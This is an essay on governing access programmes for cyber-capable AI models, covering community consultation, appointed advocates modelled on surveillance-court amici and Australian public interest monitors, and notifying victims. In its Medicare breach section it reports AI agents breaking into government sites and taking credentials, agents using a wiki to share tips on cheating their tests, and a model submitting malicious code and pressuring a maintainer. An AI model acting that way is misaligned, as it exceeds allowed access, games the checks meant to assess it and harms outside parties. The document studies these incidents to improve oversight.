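People can't give a useful opinion on "Red Team Access" unless someone explains it. At a minimum, the FDA says a consultation should cover the procedure, its risks and expected benefits, why each person won't be asked, and any way to opt out. For hospital tests, the developer can explain that a tester will try to break in, that a server may crash, and that warning every patient could also warn the staff whose alertness the hospital wants to test. The developer should also admit that patients have no practical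 way to opt out.

The developer can do all this without revealing customers' names, test dates or unfixed flaws. An invented case is often enough, and a story about a patient whose scan disappears from the system would start a better discussion than a page of policy.

### Recording what changed

An IRB that approves an emergency study over a community's objections should write down its reasons. The FDA also wants researchers to tell the public what concerns people raised and how the study changed in response. Feldman and colleagues would go further and require researchers to send the regulator a record of how they amended the trial. A developer could publish a similar record, such as the invented example below.

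| What people asked for | What the developer decided | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No tests of appointment systems during clinic hours | Agreed, unless the tester uses a copy | Testers can work at night |
| A text message to patients before each test | Refused, but hospitals must publish how many tests they had each year | Staff would hear about the test too |
| Testers should never open a real psychiatric file | Agreed for penetration tests, which will use invented patients | The test works just as well |
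| A veto for the patient council | Refused | Other hospitals' patients also depend on the results |

If nothing in the middle column ever changes, either the developer's rules were already excellent or the developer has not been listening. It can check whether it has been listening by asking a few participants, after it has decided, whether the record describes their concerns fairly.

### What it would cost

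Six locations at the sedative trial's rates would take 833 hours and cost $112,931, or about 139 hours and $18,822 each. Consultation accounted for 651 hours and $83,080, which is about $81 for each of the 1,027 people who answered a survey in person or came to a session. Disclosure cost the other $29,851, mostly for staff time.

A developer should budget for more than that. The totals leave out the central staff who wrote the templates and coached the hospitals, including a specialist with over 20 years' experience in this work. Some hospitals already had community contacts that an AI company would have to build. Staff estimated their hours from memory, and the hours per hospital ranged from 63 to 261. Some earlier trials spent $50,000 to $60,000 a site, which would come to $300,000 to $360,000 for six sites.

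Even the higher figure is small for a company like OpenAI, which has committed a billion dollars to helping frontline defenders, but only because one consultation can serve many applications. If 500 customers apply under the same rule, $112,931 comes to about $226 each. Repeating the consultation for every applicant would cost $56 million.

### Delay

The five hospitals that joined the sedative trial after its first stage took nine months to finish their consultation and disclosure, whereas Anthropic aims to decide on a Red Team application in two weeks. If the developer is revising an existing rule, a long consultation need not delay anyone, because the old rule can stay in force until the new one is ready, and applicants such as the water utility's engineer get their answers as quickly as before.

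Consulting on a new tier for a new model is harder, since the model may be out of date in nine months. The developer could start with a few small sessions, as Mayo did, and open the tier for uses that hardly anyone would object to, such as attacking a copy of a server. It could keep live hospital systems off limits until it had heard from more people. The FDA likewise accepts less consultation when researchers compare familiar treatments than when they test a new one against a placebo.

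On Steel's view, respecting people includes caring about what happens to them, so a consultation that greatly delayed a useful treatment would not be respectful. It would also be disrespectful to leave a patient's hospital open to attack for months while a developer arranges focus groups about her interests. A developer could misuse this argument to avoid consulting anyone, but it would first have to show that the delay was real and that a smaller consultation would not be enough.

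### Secrecy and friendly audiences

Consulting in secret causes its own problems. The funders of a similar HIV trial in Cameroon interviewed many women who were likely to enrol. To protect the women's privacy, the funders refused to identify them and kept the interviews separate from the team running the trial. When activists attacked the trial, the lack of public information fuelled talk of a cover-up. Some of the activists' claims were false, including one that the consent forms existed only in English, but the team was poorly placed to answer them. The authorities cancelled this trial too. A developer can avoid part of this problem by publishing how many people it consulted, what kinds of people they were and how it found them, without naming anyone.

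Publishing some rules would help attackers. If a developer announces that no customer may test ambulance dispatch systems, criminals learn that those systems may get less testing. The developer could instead discuss such a rule with a few dispatchers and paramedics who agree to keep it confidential, and publish only that a confidential rule exists.

A developer also has an incentive to invite groups that will agree with it. Better sampling reduces this problem but can't remove it while the developer chooses the sample. In emergency research, the IRB can attend the consultation meetings, require additional ones or hold its own, and the FDA warns IRBs not to treat low attendance as a sign that nobody objects. An access programme needs someone outside the company with the same powers.

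### People who get no benefit

Emergency research is justified partly because the treatment might save the unconscious patient who didn't agree to it. Many uses of AI lack this justification. The rule requires a prospect of direct benefit to the patient, and without it consultation would not be enough to let the study proceed.

Hospital patients and the image library's users may benefit from the work that puts them at risk. The people whose phones were near a kidnapper's usually gain nothing directly from having their records searched. Targets such as the wife whose husband is looking for her are worse off, because the customer intends to act against their interests.

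Public approval can't make up for the lack of individual consent. Suppose 90% of a city's residents approve of letting the police search phone records with AI, but most of them probably expect the police to search other people's records. If the remaining 10% come mainly from the neighbourhoods where the police search most, the majority has outvoted the people with the most at stake.

Consultation can still improve the rules for targets. Staff at a women's refuge could tell a developer how violent men pose as private investigators or worried relatives, and a journalists' union could explain why a list of a reporter's contacts is as dangerous as the messages. But neither group can tell whether the police have the right phone in a particular case, which takes someone who can see the file and whose job is to challenge the police's case.

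## Appointing someone to argue for people who cannot be told

When police ask a judge for permission to bug a house, the people who live there can't come to court and object, so some legal systems appoint someone to argue for them. Medical research has a milder version, in which the review board includes someone who resembles the people being studied, or who at least doesn't work for the researchers.

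In two situations, an access programme may need someone to argue for affected people who cannot be informed. One is a lawful investigation, because telling the suspect would let him destroy the evidence. The other is an unfixed software flaw, because telling the program's users would also tell criminals.

| Advocate | Who appoints them | What they see | Whether they may speak to the people concerned | Power |
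|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside or non-scientist member of an IRB | The institution that runs the board | The study documents | Yes, but they don't have to | One vote |
| Prisoner representative on an IRB | The same institution | The same documents | Yes | One vote |
| Community advisory board | Usually the research team | Whatever the researchers share | Yes, that is its purpose | Advice |
| Amicus in the US surveillance court | The court's judges | What the court considers relevant | In practice no, because the case is secret | Argument on questions the court sets |
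| UK special advocate | The Attorney General | The secret evidence | Freely at first, then only with the court's permission | Argument, and questioning witnesses |
| Public interest monitor in Queensland or Victoria | The state government | The application for a warrant | No, since that would reveal the operation | Argument before the judge |

### Seats for outsiders in medical research

An IRB's outsider and its non-scientist can be the same person. The board can't approve a study at a meeting unless a non-scientist is present, but it can do so without the outsider. For research in prisons, US rules require one member who is a prisoner or has the background to represent prisoners. A majority of the board, not counting prisoners, must also have no association with the prison apart from serving on the board. This majority rule may protect prisoners more than the reserved seat does, because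 one representative can't outvote colleagues who are reluctant to displease the warden.

IRBs must record how many members voted each way, but they don't have to publish these counts. So there are no official figures on how often an outsider or a prisoner representative has changed a study.

Community advisory boards are common in HIV research. Patients and local residents read draft plans and leaflets, ask their neighbours what they think, and suggest changes. Because the researchers then decide which suggestions to adopt, a board's influence is hard to measure.

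These arrangements work better for setting an access programme's rules than for deciding its secret cases. A former prisoner can explain what it is like to depend on a warden's goodwill, but it is much harder to find someone who resembles the unknown owner of a server that police want to break into.

### The adviser in America's secret court

The United States Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, normally hears only from the government. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, some reformers wanted a standing office whose lawyers would oppose the government's applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a Public Advocate into the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's Courts* examined this proposal. In 2015 Congress chose something weaker, the amicus curiae or "friend of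 the court", an outside adviser whom the judges call in for particular cases.

The current statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the court to appoint an amicus when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate. The amicus may address only the issues the court identifies. In July 2024, for example, the court asked its amici whether a new limit on FBI searches covered information gathered under older approvals, according to ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

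The court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* names ten people, two of whom joined in February 2026. The ten work at law firms, technology and security companies, a consultancy and a university, and none works for a civil-liberties group.

In *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, Patel and Koreh (2022) studied the first five years and called the record "mixed at best". The court appointed nobody in several cases that plainly seemed to raise new questions. When it did appoint amici, it mostly rejected their legal arguments, and it made the government change its practices only on overwhelming evidence that agencies had broken the rules. But the judges had to answer the amici's arguments, and the government published some of the decisions, so journalists and lawmakers could read those answers.

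The court has clearly refused at least one application since then. In January 2025 it appointed an amicus to consider a classified technique that the FBI wanted to use, and then denied the application. The FBI had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place or facility it wanted to monitor (ODNI, 2025). It is unclear whether the amicus affected the decision. Two months later, in another case with amici, the court approved the government's yearly surveillance plans, according to a second release from ODNI (2025).

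Appointments are rare. In 2024 the court received 352 applications, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments, which went to five people.

### What changed in 2024 and 2026

In April 2024, Congress told the court to appoint an amicus for the yearly plans under Section 702, unless the court finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Section 702 let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a court order for each person. Congress also required lawyers to examine every application for electronic surveillance of a particular American. They write to the judge about weak evidence and other flaws, and recommend approving, changing or refusing the application. The second change is closer to what a target needs, because the lawyer looks at the evidence against one person.

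The first change may not last. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), although collection can continue for up to a year under orders the court reportedly issued in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, it was still unsettled whether Congress would restore the law through the annual defence bill. If Congress doesn't, an amicus will have no new yearly plan to examine. The rule about applications aimed at Americans is in a different part of the Act and remains in force.

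Foreigners gained much less from either change. The statute lists arguments for the privacy of "United States persons" among an amicus's duties. An amicus may also address other relevant subjects, but the statute doesn't mention anyone else's privacy. Yet everyone targeted under Section 702 is a foreigner abroad. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 of them in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. If the teacher in Nairobi was one of them, no one had the specific job of arguing that the United States should not collect her messages.

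### Britain's special advocates

The British government sometimes relies on secret evidence to deport or restrict someone it considers dangerous. In such cases, the Attorney General has been able since 1997 to appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who sees the evidence and challenges it in closed hearings. The advocate can talk freely to the person until receiving the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government can object.

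This can prevent an effective defence. A special advocate who is not allowed to ask a suspect where he was on 3 May might never learn of the hospital appointment that disproves the accusation. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the government must tell a suspect under a control order enough about the allegations for him to give his advocate useful instructions. Control orders restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet.

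That remedy works only when the person already knows there is a case. Someone whose server the police are about to search can't know about it, so his advocate has to act without his instructions.

### The Australian monitors

In Queensland, police who want to plant a bug or search a home secretly must first show a draft of their warrant application to the Public Interest Monitor. The monitor, who is a barrister, and two deputies read the draft, point out its faults and appear before the judge or magistrate. According to the Public Interest Monitor's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), they made written submissions on every such application from the police and the state's anti-corruption commission. Seventy new warrants were issued that year.

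The monitor opposed two applications outright. The applicant abandoned one, and the other succeeded after a contested hearing, so outright opposition stopped about one application in 70. But the monitor also raised problems before the hearing with the applicants' lawyers, who usually corrected the warrant or supplied better material. On several other occasions, the monitor's objections led to changes in a warrant's conditions. The annual report gives no total for these changes, which probably accounted for most of the monitor's influence.

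Good conditions in a warrant can protect bystanders too. One warrant let police monitor devices in a building only while a particular person was there, which limited the monitoring of everyone else who used the building. Police mistakenly switched the devices on three times when that person was out, for less than 20 minutes in total. The monitor could report this breach because officers must send a sworn account of how they carried out each warrant.

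Victoria also has a monitor who may make submissions on warrant applications, as Integrity Oversight Victoria's *Surveillance Devices Report No 2 for 2023-24* (2025) notes. The same watchdog's *Permanent installation of listening devices in prisons* (2025) reviewed 99 warrants and found that police had not been open enough with judges and the monitor. Mondaq's *Victoria Police illegally installed permanent listening devices in prisons* reports that the devices stayed in place, while judges and the monitor believed that police were installing them temporarily for each warrant. The monitor had the right to challenge the applications but did not know the most important fact, that the devices were permanent.

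### An application from a police unit

Suppose a police cybercrime unit has a warrant to break into a server where a ransomware gang keeps the keys to its victims' files. The unit applies for access to a model that can write the exploit. OpenAI's government programme rules out offensive operations and would refuse, but suppose another developer will consider the request. The unit plans to use a flaw it has found in the server's file-sharing program, which about 3,000 businesses also run. It hasn't told the program's maintainers, because a fix would lock the police out too.

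The developer first has to choose whom the advocate will argue for. An advocate for the target would ask how the police know the gang rents the server and didn't hijack it from someone uninvolved, such as a dentist. She would also ask whether the hosting company could supply the keys, and why the police need to copy anything besides the keys.

An advocate for the maintainers and their users would care more about the flaw. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that criminals find it and attack 100 of the businesses, each day the police don't report it adds 0.1 expected victims. That comes to about three over a 30-day warrant, or 0.7 with a seven-day limit. Since the gang attacks two businesses a week, this advocate might accept the operation but insist that the police report the flaw as soon as they have the keys, or after a week at most.

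A single advocate for "the public" would have to weigh all of this against the harm to the gang's future victims, and could honestly conclude that the public wants the gang stopped, which would leave nobody to argue for the dentist. The Queensland monitor's job has the same ambiguity, since catching criminals is also in the public interest. The police can speak for the gang's victims, so the developer should give the target an advocate who represents no one else. A second advocate, with security expertise, could represent the maintainers and users. In most applications the maintainers won't need one, because the reviewer can write to them, as she did with the image library.

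#### Who should employ the advocate

An advocate employed by the developer would know the model and could start right away, but her promotion would depend on people who want the sale. A contractor would be a little freer, but would still need the developer to renew the contract. An outside body would be slower and would have to learn the technology, but it could take a case seriously without worrying about the developer's revenue.

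For the police application, the best arrangement is probably a small roster of lawyers and security specialists chosen by an outside body. The developer would pay that body a fixed annual sum, and the body would assign cases in rotation so that the developer couldn't keep choosing the most agreeable advocate. Similarly, in the American court, the judges choose the amici, not the agencies. Each advocate could serve a single term of, say, four years, so none would be hoping for reappointment.

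#### How much power to give

None of the advocates in secret cases has a veto, for good reason. A target's advocate would be doing her job if she opposed every search, so a veto would end police access. But advice alone is too weak, because a busy reviewer can ignore it and approve the application.

The developer could instead let the advocate hold the application for 48 hours and appeal to someone outside the review team, such as a retired judge. With two attacks a week, a two-day hold would mean 0.57 more expected victims (2 × 2/7) if the operation would stop the gang. An urgent case might therefore justify a shorter hold, but the delay is worth accepting to avoid breaking into the wrong server.

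American amici can't appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress would have trouble letting them, because the US Constitution allows only people with an injury of their own to bring an appeal. This limit doesn't apply to a private company, which can write a right of appeal into its own rules.

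The advocate should also see the whole application, including the warrant and the technical evidence linking the server to the gang, and be able to question the officer who wrote it. After what happened in Victoria, the officer should have to sign a statement that he has left out nothing that might change the decision. Under American law, a federal officer who intentionally misleads the surveillance court must at least be suspended without pay, or removed. A developer has no power to discipline police officers, but it can suspend their unit's access.

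#### Which applications to cover

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 applications a year for its lower tier and 200 for its highest. If an advocate spent one hour on each lower-tier application, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Spending eight hours on each highest-tier application would take 1,600 hours, roughly one person's year. The highest tier is the obvious place to start because its customers attack other people's systems. Reviewing a 1% random sample of the lower tier would add only 100 hours and would show whether dangerous applications were being approved there.

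Anyone targeted by a secret operation they haven't agreed to should have an advocate, whatever the access tier. A hospital that orders its own penetration test usually doesn't need an advocate for its patients, because consultation can settle the rules for them in advance.

The police unit may ask for a year's access instead of help with one server. The advocate could then argue about general rules but not about anyone in particular, like an amicus reviewing a yearly surveillance plan. The developer should let her argue over the conditions at the start and also require the unit to return to her with each new target before the model writes an exploit.

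### Whether an advocate nobody chose represents anyone

The server's owner did not hire the advocate, can't instruct her and doesn't know she exists. One could reasonably say she represents only her own guesses about him.

This is right about her authority. She can't consent to the search for him or bargain away his rights, and the developer should never announce that "the target's representative agreed". But her job is to find reasons against the application, which doesn't require his permission. If she shows that the server's address belonged to a dental practice until last month, that evidence is just as good whoever appointed her.

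She will still miss things. The dentist might know at once that his technician left the server unprotected in March, but she won't learn that from police files. She can partly make up for this by checking ownership records and old copies of the website. Without revealing the case, she can also ask people who have been in a similar position, such as a business whose server criminals once hijacked.

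### Whether the developer will capture her

An advocate who depends on the developer for money may go easy on it without noticing. A fixed budget and a single term reduce that risk, but capture can also come from familiarity. Someone who argues with the same police lawyers every week learns to trust the good ones and may stop checking their work. This is more likely because the job requires someone who understands police evidence, and such people have often worked with the police. Queensland's current monitor is a former federal prosecutor, which probably makes him better at spotting a weak application but may also make him more comfortable with a routine one.

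Private negotiation makes capture hard to detect. When the monitor and the police settle a problem before the hearing, the judge doesn't have to resolve it and the warrant improves. But a monitor who had grown too close to the police would also contest very few hearings. To tell the difference, an outsider needs a record of what the monitor asked for and what she accepted instead.

Somebody should also check the advocate's work. Integrity Oversight Victoria's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists the state's monitor among the bodies it oversees, alongside the police. An access programme could have an independent auditor read a sample of the advocate's files each year, including cases where she raised no objection.

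### Whether losing every time gives the programme cover

In 2004 Ian Macdonald, one of Britain's most experienced special advocates, resigned over the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. He felt that his presence gave the system a false legitimacy. An access programme that ignores its advocate can still name her on its website, and this may make the public more willing to accept the programme than if it had no advocate.

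Some advocates will do good and still lose often. Police who know that an advocate will examine their evidence may drop their worst applications and improve the rest, which leaves her few cases she can win. The amici that Patel and Koreh studied also mostly lost, but they left arguments that other people could use. An advocate who loses in secret achieves much less, because nobody outside learns what the developer rejected.

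The test is whether the advocate can change the decision on a bad application. The auditor could check this by planting a few invented applications each year without telling the advocate or the reviewers which ones they are. In one, the server might belong to a dentist, with the evidence on page 40. If the advocate misses it, she needs more time or better training. If she finds it and the developer approves the application anyway, the programme isn't giving her any real influence over its decisions.

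### Signs an outsider could look for

A developer can publish useful numbers without naming a customer or a target. It should report how many applications each tier received, how many the advocate examined, how often she objected, and whether those applications were then withdrawn, refused, approved with new conditions or approved as written. It should also count changes made in private negotiation. Such a count would have shown much more of the Queensland monitor's work.

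How much influence an advocate appears to have depends on which decisions the developer counts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the American surveillance court received 257 draft applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025. It modified 82 of them, refused part of what the government wanted in 15, and refused three completely. Of the 250 final applications that sought electronic surveillance, the court modified only eight and approved collection in all 250. The drafts show far more of the court's influence because the government revises or withdraws applications before the final stage. A developer that reported only final decisions could make a strong advocate look useless, or hide that it had never given her any work.

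Even the better count doesn't show who caused a change. In 2024 the court modified 64 of 308 comparable drafts, or 21%, and in 2025 the share rose to 32%. Congress had just told lawyers to examine applications aimed at Americans, so the lawyers may have contributed to the rise, but the judges may also have become stricter or the drafts may have been worse. An access programme can avoid this uncertainty by recording who first raised each problem.

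Short explanations of decisions would also help. For example, "The advocate objected that police had not shown who owned a server, and we refused access until they did" reveals nothing useful to a gang. An outsider would learn more from a year of such entries than from the advocate's success rate, which a timid advocate can raise by objecting only when she is sure to win.

An outsider can also tell that something is probably wrong if three advocates resign in two years, or if their budget falls as applications rise. The contract should let a departing advocate explain publicly why she left, provided she doesn't identify a case, because the people she argued for will never be able to complain about how the developer treated her.

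## Telling people they were harmed, hearing complaints and paying compensation

Even with careful reviewers and good advocates, an access programme will approve some work that goes wrong. Somebody then has to notice the harm, tell the people affected, hear their complaints, put right what they can and pay compensation for the rest. Each step depends on the one before. If a tester attacks a dentist's server by mistake, the dentist can't complain unless she knows about the attack, and she can't claim compensation unless someone has identified the firm responsible.

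### What researchers must report

SACHRP quotes the US rule on promptly reporting unexpected problems that endanger "subjects or others". The rule requires reports to the IRB, the institution's officials, the head of the government department concerned and the Office for Human Research Protections. It does not require a report to the injured person, such as a flatmate infected by a volunteer in a vaccine trial, and SACHRP lets the IRB decide whether to inform outsiders.

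If an access programme required reports only of "unexpected" harm, a tester who had warned on the application form that the appointment server might crash could argue that the crash was expected and didn't need to be reported. A developer should ask for a report of any serious harm to outsiders, whether or not anyone predicted it.

The families in the Tuskegee study waited decades for help. The study began in 1932 and ended only in 1972, after a journalist exposed it. The men's lawsuit led to a settlement in 1974 that included lifetime medical care, and in 1975 the government extended help to the wives and children who had probably caught syphilis from them. According to SACHRP, people affected by similar American experiments in Guatemala were still seeking reparations in 2022.

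Medical care suited this injury better than a single payment, because untreated syphilis can damage the heart and brain many years later. A stolen psychiatric file can also harm its subject long after the theft, for instance when they apply for a job.

### Warnings to people targeted with spyware

Since 2021, Apple has warned iPhone users when it believes someone has targeted them with the kind of spyware sold to governments. The Human Rights Watch employee whose hacking NSO could not explain learned of the hack from one of these warnings, and WhatsApp sent a similar warning to the Italian editor Francesco Cancellato. Apple doesn't name the attacker or explain how it detected the attack, because attackers could use the explanation to avoid detection. The warning is still useful because the recipient can have an expert examine the phone and tell their contacts to be careful.

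These warnings came from the companies whose products the spyware attacked, not from the companies that sold it. An AI developer that discovers misuse could similarly ask a company closer to the victim to help. For example, the developer may not know who runs a particular server, but the hosting company does.

WhatsApp also had the evidence and money to sue. In 2019 it accused NSO of using its service to target about 1,400 people with Pegasus. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

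WhatsApp brought the case, not the people targeted. The compensation was for WhatsApp's own costs in dealing with the attack. It comes to about $318 per person targeted, but the judgment gave those people none of it. The order to stop is probably worth more to them, although it protects them from only one spyware company on one app. A journalist suing alone would have struggled to prove the same facts, because much of the evidence was on WhatsApp's servers. An AI developer may hold similar evidence, and could promise in advance to preserve it and give injured people the parts they need for a claim.

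### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending and retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

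| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
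| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The company offered to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence. It also wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. But Stanciuc (2026) later reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the agent had taken login credentials. If so, the first notice was wrong, and an agency that thinks its passwords are safe may not change them. A first notice should list what the sender hasn't yet checked, and the sender should correct any errors in writing.

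OpenAI's models had also accessed three other Australian government sites without permission. According to Stanciuc, the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI had found the activity about six weeks before it told the institute. It may have told the institute last because the material the agents downloaded there appears to have been public.

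OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. The company offered to set up a taskforce of outside local experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year, and to give Australian governments and businesses credits from its billion-dollar fund for defenders. The credits may prevent later attacks, but they don't compensate agencies for the time their analysts spent investigating this one.

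### Where the 92 days went

OpenAI took 54 days to find and record the breach and another 29 to report it, and the news then took nine days to reach the top of the Australian government. The EU's GDPR generally requires an organisation to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it. The same deadline here would have brought OpenAI's email forward by 26 days but would not have shortened the first 54 days.

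A deadline that starts when a company discovers harm also gives the company a reason not to look for it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was reviewing old training runs after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. An access programme therefore also needs a deadline for checking, such as one week to review each warning from the highest tier.

A review by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. One of its 18 recommendations was that the government consider compulsory reporting with a time limit. The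 government accepted all 18 on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this created no reporting duty and set no start date. A day later, So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, reported that the government had announced an AI safety regulator.

OpenAI says its models took no individual patients' records, so there were no patients to warn. If there had been, telling Services Australia might not have been enough. ANAO, the national auditor, found that the agency had taken at least 50 days to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 earlier data breaches (71%), according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A developer that notifies an organisation should ask when it will tell the people affected. If the organisation misses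 that date, the developer should contact the privacy regulator itself.

Some victims have no security staff to receive a notice. OpenAI's agents also wrote about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. They used it to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests (Fortune, 2026). Outside researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and made the episode public in September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged not having publicly disclosed it and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had sent notices about its agents' activity to more than 100 organisations.

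A single volunteer can also be the victim. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The maintainer still needs to know that the messages came from a model under test, because keeping a project safe means deciding which contributors to trust. The Linux maintainers in the Minnesota study were in much the same position, except that researchers had planned that deception.

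In both incidents the model misbehaved on its own, without misuse by an approved customer. They are still useful evidence about notifying non-users, because notification should have been easier than after a customer's misuse. OpenAI had run the agent itself, so it held the records and had no customer's confidentiality to protect, yet it took 83 days to send an email. If a security firm had used OpenAI's model to break into the site, OpenAI would also have had to work out which customer was responsible and whether that customer had permission.

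### Finding the customer behind an attack

Victims like the dentist seldom know whether an attacker used a model, or which one, because an exploit looks much the same no matter who or what wrote it. Only the developer and the customer have records that connect the attack to an account.

Those records have to be searchable. OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data to find out whom its agents had affected, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). One machine reading a gigabyte a second would take about 19 months to read it all once. A developer could instead keep a small index that records the time, the system's address and the customer's account number whenever an agent contacts an outside system. Searching the index for the address of the dentist's system and the date of the attack would take seconds.

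The index would miss attacks that the customer launches from its own computers. The tester who mistyped the dentist's address may have done so after the model had written the exploit, in which case the address would never appear in the developer's records. Customers in the highest tier should therefore keep their own list of every system they attack and search it when the developer forwards a complaint. To stop them from quietly editing the list, the developer could have them send a short code each day, computed from that day's entries. If anyone changed an entry later, the code would no longer match. A dishonest customer could still leave an attack off the list, but honest mistakes are probably more common.

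### What the records cost in privacy

Keeping records for longer helps victims prove what happened, but it also makes the records a more valuable target for theft. Suppose a developer's customers run 200 hospital tests a month, and each test brings five real patient files into the model's traffic. The developer will hold 1,000 files at any time if it keeps everything for 30 days, and 24,000 if it keeps everything for two years. Those patients never agreed to let an AI company store their records.

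Thirty days is too short, however. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, so under a 30-day limit the evidence would already have been deleted. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full transcripts for 90 days, about 3,000 files in this example, and the index for two years. Testing with invented patients would reduce the number of real files much further.

The index is sensitive too, because it shows which hospitals had tests and when. The developer could replace each address with a scrambled version and scramble the dentist's address in the same way when it searches. The scrambling has to use a secret key, preferably one that an outside body holds. Without a key, a thief could scramble every possible address and look for matches, because IPv4, the older and still common numbering system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses.

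A hospital that uses Anthropic's programme with no data retention should have to keep the index itself and answer complaints from it.

### A deadline, and when to extend it

A developer could promise to notify a victim within three days of having good reason to believe that someone had used its model to harm them. Customers would have the same deadline for telling the developer. OpenAI's customers already have to report suspected misuse to the company immediately, so the new part would be telling the victim.

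The first notice can be short. It should explain what happened and when, what information the attacker may have seen, what the recipient should do today and whom to call. If nobody acknowledges it within a day, the developer should phone the recipient, then try the hosting company or the national cybersecurity agency.

An unfixed software flaw is a poor reason to delay telling people they were harmed. The developer can tell the dentist privately that someone broke into her server and how to protect it, while keeping the details of the flaw from everyone else until there is a fix.

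A police investigation is a better reason to delay notice, but the delay needs an end date. American wiretapping law generally requires the judge to ensure that people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days of the surveillance ending. The judge can also include other people whose conversations the police recorded, and can postpone the notice for good cause. A developer could make similar terms a condition of access for police. If the cybercrime unit breaks into a server and finds that it belongs to a dentist, someone outside the unit could approve a delay of 30 days at a time. If nobody renews the delay, the notice should go out automatically.

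When police use an AI model to search 40,000 people's phone records for a kidnapper, a published notice is probably enough for most of those people. The 40 or so whom the model wrongly flags need individual notice, because a false match can lead to a police visit or a mark on their record.

A notice can do harm if it reaches the wrong person, as the questionnaire in the Virginia twin study did. A letter about a stolen psychiatric file could reveal its contents to a whole household, and an email to a woman hiding from her husband may go to an account he can read. The developer should keep the first message vague and offer a phone number, or contact her through a women's refuge if one is already helping her.

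### Complaints from people without an account

The dentist shouldn't need an account with an AI company to complain to it, or have to guess which company to write to. Developers could share one complaints office. On its form, she would give details she can know, such as her server's address, the time of the attack and any files the attacker left behind. The office would send the address and time to each developer, which would have ten days to search its index and, where necessary, ask its customers to search their lists.

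Criminals would also use the office, so it can't always give complainants a plain yes or no. A ransomware gang, for example, could complain about an imaginary attack on its server to find out whether the police had access to it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about secret surveillance, tells unsuccessful complainants only that it has made no determination in their favour, so they don't learn whether anyone was watching them. The complaints office could use a similar formula while a lawful investigation continues, provided that an independent person with access to the files has checked the real answer.

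That wording is frustrating for an innocent person, who may go away believing nothing happened, so the office should use it only when an approved delay is in force or a different answer would reveal one. The office would also have to reopen the complaint when the delay ends, without waiting for the dentist to ask again.

The reviewer who approved a customer should not decide complaints about that customer. A reviewer who has vouched for a firm will more readily believe that a dentist's technician who complains about it has misread the logs.

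People harmed by a refusal need a different process. The households that depend on the small water utility won't know to complain, but its engineer can complain for them. The most useful response is for another reviewer to reconsider the refusal quickly. Compensation would be hard to justify, because the households would have to show that the engineer would have found the flaw in time if she'd had the model.

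### Putting things right

Before anyone discusses money, the customer should stop the activity, help close the security hole it used and delete the data it took. The developer should have the outside body keep a sealed copy of the evidence before the customer deletes anything. Otherwise, the deletion would protect the dentist's privacy but also remove the evidence she needs for her claim.

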